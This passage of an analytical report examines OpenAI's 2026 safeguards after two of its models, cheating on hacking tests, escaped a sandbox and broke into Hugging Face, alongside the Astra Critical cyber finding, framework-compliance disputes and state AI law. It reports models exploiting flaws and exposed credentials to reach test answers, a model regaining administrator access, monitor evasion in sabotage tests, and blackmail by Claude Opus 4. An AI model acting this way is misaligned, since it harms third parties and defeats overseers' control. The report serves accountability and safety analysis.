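As far as the public evidence shows, neither the blackmail by Claude Opus 4 nor the sandbox escape by Mythos Preview led to the safeguards that reporters connected with it. But a model's misbehavior can lead a company to tighten its safeguards, as it did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, so a reader who knows those two cases would be wrong to dismiss every such story. In July, two of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models. In August, the company concluded that a different model, Astra, might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Both events led to new safeguards, and OpenAI announced many of them together.

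### The intrusion and the weeks that followed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It had turned off the filters that protect the versions customers use and ran the tests in a sandbox without direct internet access. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the models found unknown flaws in an internal software service, reached the internet through it and searched for the answers to the exercises. They used credentials that other people had left exposed online, along with further flaws, to get into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

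An unreleased research model did most of this. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were already using with stronger safeguards. OpenAI had not intended either model to attack Hugging Face. The two models were trying to cheat on a test, parts of which may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and 93% of the exercises the models discussed with one another were among those 198.

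OpenAI announced its concern about Astra 17 days after it disclosed its part in the intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI follows up a security alert, stops the tests and finds the link to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
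| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes new safeguards and a two-week training pause, and gives both developments as reasons |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report on the intrusion |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold |
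| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI was already slowing down its research before it announced anything about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who told a security conference earlier that week that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

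### Why OpenAI put Astra at Critical

OpenAI based its August warning on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and by September it had more evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In each, it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

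This is strong evidence of skill but weaker evidence of breadth, because one way to meet the Critical threshold requires a model to do this in "many" well-defended systems, and OpenAI described only a few examples.

None of the evidence came from the intrusion, and Astra also behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added bait, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, as the models had done in July. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. (OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable.)

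OpenAI classified the models by capability. It put its strictest safeguards on Astra and kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had broken into Hugging Face. A ranking by misconduct would have put GPT-5.6 Sol in the worse position.

The safeguards for Critical still have to deal with conduct. OpenAI wanted to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra carrying out an attack that nobody asked for. A capability finding therefore led to measures against misbehaviour, which is partly why the threshold decision and the incident are easy to confuse.

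### Which measure came from which event

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company put strict controls on training and testing after the intrusion to fix the weaknesses the attack had exposed. "Soon after", it determined that Astra might reach Critical and strengthened the safeguards again. Using this account and the company's other announcements, an outsider can attribute most of the measures to either the intrusion or the Critical determination.

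| Measure | Cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the research model | Incident | It did most of the hacking, and OpenAI acted in July |
| Pausing research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Incident | OpenAI did this immediately after the intrusion |
| Two-week pause in some frontier training | Both, but mainly the incident | OpenAI gave both reasons in August, and in September described the pause as time to harden its training systems after the intrusion |
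| Holding back the largest training run | Both | OpenAI wanted safer training systems and more evidence of good behaviour |
| Stronger isolation of research work | Both | The requirements cover frontier research generally, with the strictest level for Astra and other cyber work |
| Monitoring all training and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Both, but mainly the incident | It closes a gap that the intrusion exposed |
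| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | Astra's capability | OpenAI added this when it could not rule out Critical |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra's capability | OpenAI gave only this reason on 7 August |
| Limiting access to Astra's advanced cyber features | Astra's capability | It keeps the features from attackers |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote only that the pause applied to its "latest models intended for deployment". On 1 September, it confirmed that this included some of Astra's training. The intrusion interrupted work on Astra, even though Astra had no part in it, because OpenAI was repairing a weakness in systems it uses to train many models.

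The incident and the threshold decision both delayed Astra's release. An OpenAI spokesperson said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face, and then we took extra time" to make the launch safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI has not said how many weeks of the delay each caused, and outsiders cannot work it out without dates for the two-week pause.

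Monitoring is the measure reporters could most easily credit to the wrong event, because OpenAI has two new rules for it. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not the tests in which the intrusion began. Under the first new rule, it monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated reviewers. These examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. In the most serious cases, the system pages staff, who must stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

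OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, so the first rule fits the incident well. The second rule extends the monitoring to everything Astra does with tools, including ordinary work inside the company, and OpenAI dates it to the Astra finding. The monitoring needs a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used by the work it covers. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the monitors.

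The reason for limiting access is easier to identify. No customer took part in the July intrusion, so restricting what customers can do would not have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that, without safeguards, Astra's cyber abilities "could also make attackers more effective". OpenAI first gave the advanced features to a small group of testers responsible for protecting critical systems, and planned to widen access later.

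The partial pause on Astra is harder to classify than the table suggests. OpenAI's only stated reason was capability, but the company had been writing tougher security requirements since the intrusion, so the intrusion probably influenced the standard that work on Astra had to meet. The pause was also narrower than many headlines implied. On 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the requirements and continued, while "a significant number" of other jobs were on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

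### How the coverage changed in August

Most reporters explained the 7 August announcement well. Axios reported that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities and that Astra had not been involved in the intrusion. The AI-generated summary in The Straits Times article *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) correctly attributed the pause to Astra's "advanced cybersecurity abilities" and mentioned the recent breaches separately, as a reason for stronger safety checks.

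ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* did the most to prevent confusion, because its headline ended "but it’s not the one that breached Hugging Face". Few readers get past a headline, so the distinction belonged there. ITPro also wrote in the headline that Astra had passed a "critical threshold", which OpenAI did not confirm until September. The article's text was more careful, reporting only that OpenAI suspected this.

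Some reports blurred the reason without getting it wrong. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the slowdown is "specifically because of cyber concerns", but its next sentence is about slowing development "when unexpected behaviors emerge". OpenAI had found Astra to be highly skilled and had not reported any misbehaviour by it. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted on a US congressman's website, places the decision "amid a wave of security incidents" and mentions lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. "Amid" describes the timing accurately but doesn't explain the cause.

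The announcement of 18 August was harder to summarise, and the headlines focused on the intrusion. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) and Citizen Digital's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), an AFP news agency story, both used "after". The word is defensible here because the attack did cause much of the slowdown, although it was misleading in the Opus 4 story. ABC News mentioned Astra's test results further down. It also wrote that OpenAI "would pause" some training, but OpenAI was describing a two-week pause in the past tense.

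Three outlets gave both causes in the text of their stories. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) called the intrusion "the trigger", then added the Astra finding and Sam Altman's remark that the decision wasn't about a single incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* mentioned only the intrusion in its headline, but its first sentence gave both causes and kept the "may" in OpenAI's statement about Astra. TechSpot dropped the "may", writing that Astra "has" critical capabilities.

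The claim became more specific in shorter reports:

- iTnews' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security* told readers in its key points that OpenAI had put Astra's training on hold after an agent hacked Hugging Face. The key points do not mention the threshold.
- CFi.CN's *OpenAI因AI代理黑客事件暂停Astra模型训练* (2026), from a Chinese financial site, states the cause outright: OpenAI paused Astra's training because of the hacking incident. The article itself mentions that OpenAI had tightened controls on Astra under its framework on 7 August.
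- InternetUA's *OpenAI уповільнила розробку моделі Astra після інциденту зі зломом Hugging Face* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a story in The Guardian, has a headline about OpenAI slowing Astra after the hack. Its first sentence is about OpenAI slowing its AI development in general.

These reports are partly right, since the two-week pause did include some of Astra's training. But they mistakenly present the intrusion as the whole explanation, when OpenAI had restricted work on Astra eleven days earlier for a different reason. The headline of Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* includes both causes, ending with "After Hugging Face Breach & Astra Cybersecurity Concerns".

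OpenAI added to the confusion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios understood OpenAI to be making the weaker claim that they were not simply a reaction to it. Eight days later, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards "in response to this incident and, separately," because of Astra's capabilities. Reporters who kept the hack in their headlines were therefore closer to OpenAI's later account than its own briefing was. However, Forlini overstated what OpenAI had concluded about Astra's capabilities, writing that the company "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk.

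### Two entries in the OECD's incident monitor

Databases preserve news accounts for researchers and officials to use later. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It defines an incident as involving harm that has happened, and a hazard as something that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor has separate entries for OpenAI's threshold decision and the incident at the company. Their text is marked as AI-generated and comes with a warning not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its members.

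The summary in OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* states that OpenAI "paused development and testing of its advanced AI models, including Astra," after the hack. The pause did follow the hack, and Astra was among the models affected. But the summary omits the Critical threshold, so anyone who reads only this entry will think the hack was the only reason for the pause.

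A separate flaw in the explanation of why the event counts as an incident is the claim that OpenAI's slowdown "further confirms the presence of significant risks". A company may slow down only because it cannot rule out a danger, so a slowdown alone does not confirm one. If a database counts precautions as evidence of danger, a careful company will look worse in it than a careless one. In this case, the models had broken into another company's systems, which was better evidence of risk than the slowdown.

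OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* correctly attributes the pause to the possibility that Astra could find and exploit zero-days by itself. The entry classes this as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm. However, its summary overstates the scope of the pause. It says OpenAI paused Astra's development and was adding controls before "any further development", but OpenAI had paused only the activities that did not yet meet its requirements. The summary also cites "internal and external assessments", whereas OpenAI had cited internal tests and unspecified expert assessments, and was still planning its tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

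The classifications are better than the summaries. The intrusion harmed a third party and Astra had not, so it is right to label the intrusion an incident and Astra a hazard. A researcher could use these labels, but should go back to OpenAI's announcements for the causes.

### When an incident is also evidence of capability

The intrusion was more than an example of bad conduct. Unlike the simulated networks on which developers test hacking skill, Hugging Face had real production systems and a security team that detected the attack and stopped it. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) concluded that abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". An incident of this kind can be better evidence of capability than a high test score, and a company that ignored it when setting safeguards would be negligent. (Whether the two models had themselves reached Critical is a separate dispute.)

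The incident is weaker evidence about Astra, which, as OpenAI said, did not take part in exploiting Hugging Face. But the technical report describes a closer connection than that denial might suggest. On 19 July, in a separate test run, another unreleased model from the same family as Astra used material left behind by the earlier activity to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stresses that this was a distinct model with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The company's shorter account of the incident, published the same day, does not mention the family connection.

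Models in one family presumably share much of their early training, so the episode gives some reason to expect strong hacking skills in Astra too. Astra's post-training was different, so the episode is weaker evidence of how it would behave. OpenAI did not cite the episode as a reason for its August finding, and its later tests of Astra are much better evidence. Still, when discussing these events, it is safer to call Astra "a different model" than "an unrelated model".

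### Three questions for separating the causes

Suppose a colleague reads that OpenAI halted Astra because its AI had hacked Hugging Face, and asks whether this is true.

Astra was not one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI cannot have restrained it for taking part. The incident and the restraints could still be connected, because the incident exposed weaknesses in systems that Astra shared with other models.

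The controls OpenAI introduced in July cannot have resulted from test results it obtained in August. Measures introduced after 7 August could have resulted from either event, so their dates alone don't show which one led to them.

**What reason did the company give for that measure?** On 7 August, OpenAI attributed its pause of some Astra work to Astra's capabilities. On 18 August, it gave two reasons for a longer list of measures, with details on each one further down the announcement. A written notice is usually a better guide than a remark at a press briefing, and a later technical document may be better still. OpenAI did not state clearly until September that the two-week pause had included Astra.

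The colleague's version is therefore partly true. OpenAI paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, after other models broke into Hugging Face. It restricted work on Astra further because it could not rule out that Astra could carry out serious cyberattacks by itself.

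## Judging whether a developer kept its own commitments

Once readers know why a developer activated its safeguards, they can check whether it activated everything it had promised. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. In July, several AI safety experts argued that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level. Critics of Anthropic say it dropped one promise before it was due and kept another late. All these disputes are about short passages in the frameworks, and the companies' unclear wording caused much of the disagreement.

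### How to check a commitment

A reader can do most of the work with public documents:

1. Get the version of the framework that was in force on the day of the decision. Axios wrote in August 2026 that most of OpenAI's framework dates back to 2023, but the text that applied was from April 2025 and tracks a different list of dangers. Check that it is the right document, too, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has its own risk tiers and its own rules for changes.
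2. Find the clause, then look elsewhere in the document for definitions and exceptions. For example, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer.
3. List the clause's conditions one by one, and note whether "and" or "or" joins them.
4. Compare each condition with the system card. Keep a dated copy, since developers edit these reports after release. OpenAI (2026) amended the one for GPT-6 Astra on 22 and 29 September.
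5. Ask the developer about any gap, including which version it applied, how it read the clause and what evidence it had.

The last step matters because system cards are incomplete. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases and information about the safeguards on any model past the High threshold, but it allows itself redactions. Its public account of the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex summarises a longer internal report. A safeguard may therefore exist even if the card doesn't mention it. OpenAI also describes the safeguards listed in its framework's appendix as illustrations, so leaving one out does not by itself break a promise.

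A company can also change a commitment before it falls due. Doing so does not break the commitment, but people who relied on the old text may still have good reason to object.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed safeguards against misalignment

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported the group's argument five days after the release, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity but apparently had not added the required protections against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group also alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

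A table in OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI treated the model in question as High, and its public defence did not dispute that its staff used the model on a large scale.

OpenAI relied on the framework's neighbouring column, which describes the risk. According to that column, a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine OpenAI's control of every other danger. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without a person directing it, a series of actions long enough for something like a major cyberattack. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that it would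 make this explicit in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to succeed at sabotage. But the framework's appendix already provides for such models, since it lets OpenAI meet the misalignment standard by showing a "Lack of Autonomous Capability". That option would have almost no use if the standard never applied to models without long-range autonomy.

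Another passage fits either reading. In its entry on long-range autonomy, the framework's table of Research Categories requires a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked area. OpenAI can take this to mean only models that also have long-range autonomy, but taken literally it covers every High model, including those OpenAI had been treating as High in biology since July 2025.

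In practice, the readings differ on the burden of proof. OpenAI held that it had no obligation until it had reason to think the model was autonomous, while the Midas Project held that OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy or otherwise protect against the model's misconduct.

OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that the model lacked autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its system card describes the model as having "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

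Some evidence also supported OpenAI. The framework's definition requires much more than working for a long time, and GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of Irregular's realistic multistage attack scenarios. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the substitute tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

However, OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule that out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it.

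Nor could OpenAI fall back on its monitoring of staff use, which it considered inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

The text supports the Midas Project's view that the requirement applied. It is less clear that OpenAI failed to meet it, because a well-supported case that the model lacked autonomy would have been enough. But OpenAI argued that it didn't need to make that case, and it published only a brief statement of its view. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI has a procedure for amending its framework, but it published its clarification in a system card note on launch day.

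No regulator or court is publicly known to have ruled on the complaint. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Six months later, OpenAI was still applying the version with the disputed wording.

The argument resumed after the Hugging Face intrusion, when Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or every other use of its models with tools. That supports Johnston's concern but does not settle the February complaint, which was about a different model. The intrusion also began during tests, and the framework is unclear about whether tests count as "large-scale internal deployment".

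### Whether the models in the Hugging Face incident had reached Critical

In July, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quoted several people who thought the models that broke into Hugging Face might already have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased research model met the criteria. Johnston thought it would meet the definition on a plain reading. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this but promised a technical report.

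The definition of Critical offers two routes, and a model needs to meet only one of them.

| Route | Condition | What the incident showed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Finds zero-days and turns them into working attacks | Yes |
| First | Does so at "all severity levels" | Unclear |
| First | Does so in many hardened, critical, real-world systems | Doubtful, since the models used zero-days against only a few systems |
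| First | Needs no human intervention | Yes |
| Second | Devises and carries out new attack strategies from beginning to end | Probably, though the models also used passwords and keys that people had left exposed |
| Second | Succeeds against hardened targets | Probably |
| Second | Has only a high-level goal to work from | Largely, since their task was to solve test exercises and nobody told them to attack Hugging Face |

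Johnston himself questioned whether the flaws were severe enough, suggesting that the models might have to demonstrate a more serious kind, such as one that gives control of an operating system's kernel, the core that manages everything else. The incident does not provide a clear example. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a kernel flaw inside the company's own systems on 19 July, but the flaw was already public and so was not a zero-day.

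But this doubt affects only the first route. The experts had a stronger case under the second, which does not specify a severity or require success against "many" systems. OpenAI's own descriptions support that case. In July, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed advanced models could find and exploit "novel attack paths in real-world systems". Its technical report concluded that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The framework's column on risk also gives attacks using new zero-days as an example of novel operations, and OpenAI had relied on that column in February to interpret its rules.

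Whether the model met the threshold is still debatable. The stronger objection is that the threshold was meant to be very hard to reach. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called it "extremely high" long before the incident. The other objection is that the definition concerns what a model can do, whereas the incident involved about 1,200 agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The agents shared what they learned, and one alone might have failed. This seems a weak reason to call the model less dangerous, since anyone who can run one copy can usually run more.

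OpenAI later answered part of the question. On 7 August, it said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. On 1 September, it called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical. OpenAI had therefore not rated the research model Critical, but this doesn't show that it had assessed the model and found it below the threshold. In July, it had promised to take its review to its safety committees under the framework, but it has not published a reasoned finding on the research model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had said that if the incident did not cross the line, OpenAI needed to say much more about "how this threshold works".

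A Critical rating would have changed little for the research model, because OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it by 25 July. Astra's later rating does not prove either side right, because Astra was a different model with its own test results.

Astra raises a separate compliance question. The framework calls for a halt until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the April 2025 version contains no such standard. On 7 August, OpenAI announced stricter controls and paused only the Astra work that fell short of them. Anyone checking this decision should ask whether those controls amounted to the missing standard, and who at OpenAI decided that they did. OpenAI had also written that it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still planning the update on 18 August.

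### Two complaints about Anthropic

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, critics noticed that it had not fully done so.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 rewrite had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments whenever it liked, citing the board approval it needs. The company later said that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4.

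Anthropic did not break its current policy by releasing Opus 4, because the version in force, 2.2, no longer contained the promise. Its point about thresholds is only a partial answer. The original commitment also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to the next level, and the policy did not include those in detail.

Anthropic also deserves some criticism for how it handled the change. The main list of changes on its website did not mention the dropped promise. Readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, to find it.

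The possible defence that Anthropic had not technically "reached" ASL-3, because it had applied the safeguards as a precaution, relies on a poor reading of a commitment to prepare in advance. That reading would let a company postpone its promise for as long as it remained unsure about its model.

The other complaint is about timing. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* examines two duties in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic must publish an updated risk discussion when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models.

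Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. It had begun using the model internally on 24 February, 42 days earlier, and many of its launch partners had been using it for several weeks.

On public deployment, the policy does not define the term. A commenter under the post argued that it naturally means a release to the general public, in which case the duty never applied to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic cited this very duty in the model's system card when it explained its risk analysis. That suggests Anthropic thought a limited release was enough to trigger the duty, and it is then hard to see why the partners' earlier access did not count. (The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have copied the paragraph from an older system card or written it when planning a wider release.)

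The 30-day rule is even harder to apply. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model poses significant additional risks, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. If Anthropic had made it on 24 February, its discussion would have been due in late March. If it made the determination after about 8 March, or never made it, it was on time. Anthropic described the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could support either conclusion. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's own models, whether the rule applied. Its answer was that there was a strong case that it did, but the author was less sure.

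The complaint about the partners' access is the stronger of the two. Anthropic does not appear to have answered either complaint publicly, and the commenter who defended the company doesn't work there. The author concedes that much of this is nitpicking, but argues that a company that can't follow its own checklist will struggle with harder decisions under the same time pressure.

### What misreadings do to accountability

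A critic who believes that Anthropic activated ASL-3 because of blackmail will check whether the new safeguards stop blackmail. Those safeguards don't stop it, so the critic may accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise it never made. Anthropic can easily rebut that accusation, and nobody has checked whether it kept its actual commitment.

A critic who knew that the danger was weapons misuse could have asked whether filters for biological weapons alone were enough under a CBRN threshold, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The critic could also have asked why Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before the release.

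Developers can also defend themselves by saying that critics misread their commitments. OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misinterpreted its framework, while admitting that the wording was ambiguous. But a reader who follows the ordinary meaning of an ambiguous text hasn't made a mistake. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. The same reasoning applies to frameworks, though they aren't contracts, because the developer chose the words and can correct them. A commenter on the Mythos complaint similarly wrote that Anthropic should "stop making ambiguous commitments" if it didn't want people to hold it to them.

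It is fair to judge a developer by the ordinary meaning of its commitments as they read on the day it acted. A later clarification is some evidence of what the developer intended, but it should change the rule only for future decisions.

### Who decides, and who can check

In all these cases, the company decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board's safety committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

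Outside reviewers see more than the public does, but the company usually sets the limits of their work. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI asked METR whether the company had justified its thresholds clearly and gathered the evidence properly. METR noted that it was "not asked to assess whether these threshold justifications were valid". Such a review can find that a company explained its decision well without establishing that the decision was right.

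The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had similar limits. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research (2026) sent three people to work at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, although OpenAI's technical report traces related activity back to April. They reported that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their work is good independent evidence of what the agents did. However, their task was to understand the models' behaviour, and OpenAI kept the decision about Critical.

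In a 4 August letter to OpenAI from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated. The letter is an accusation, not a finding, and the failure it alleges would matter whether or not any model had reached a threshold.

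## Working out what the law requires

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a developer that ignores its own framework, which previously risked little more than bad publicity. The European Union has its own rules for the most capable models, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Six large companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House.

Neither state law requires a developer to announce or explain stronger safeguards at the time it activates them, and the EU's code of practice doesn't either. Developers have to publish some of this information when they release a model, and they give some of it to officials in confidence.

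### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets and tests for capability thresholds and how it applies safeguards based on the results, but it chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

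A company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A company that invented a weapons danger to hide its model's misconduct could therefore be sued. The ban covers only developers, so it would not apply to a newspaper that gave the wrong reason for a company's safeguards.

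When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the other steps it took under its framework. It can do this in a system card. If Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 today, it would have to summarise the test results and the safeguards that its policy required, but it would not have to explain which result led to which safeguard. The law also requires developers to list general restrictions on how people may use a model, but it does not require them to give reasons for those restrictions.

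SB 53 is clearer about limited releases than Anthropic's policy is. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners so that they could secure their own software, which probably counts as deployment.

Astra was still in development when OpenAI restricted work on it in August 2026, so no launch report was due. The closest requirement in SB 53 is that large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential. OpenAI's public announcement seems to have gone further than SB 53 required.

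Incidents have their own reporting procedure. The state's page for it, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, takes confidential reports from both developers and the public. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognises only four kinds of incident:

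- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

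Opus 4's blackmail would not qualify, because it harmed nobody and happened in a test Anthropic built to produce it. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify. It apparently injured no one, and damage of $1 billion seems unlikely, which leaves deception as the only likely ground. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exception for deception tests might not apply. But the models got out through a software flaw, and whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI is debatable.

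An incident that led several states to write to OpenAI may therefore fall outside California's definition. The public can't find out whether OpenAI reported it, because the state's public records law does not cover these reports. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised and combined information, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

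### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but thought it lacked "adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act into line with California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains those amendments, repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the launch report and the four kinds of incident.

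*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's 72-hour limit for reporting an incident with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. New York could probably use that power to require developers to give notice when they activate stronger safeguards, without passing another law.

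Federal law could still override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace the state ones.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

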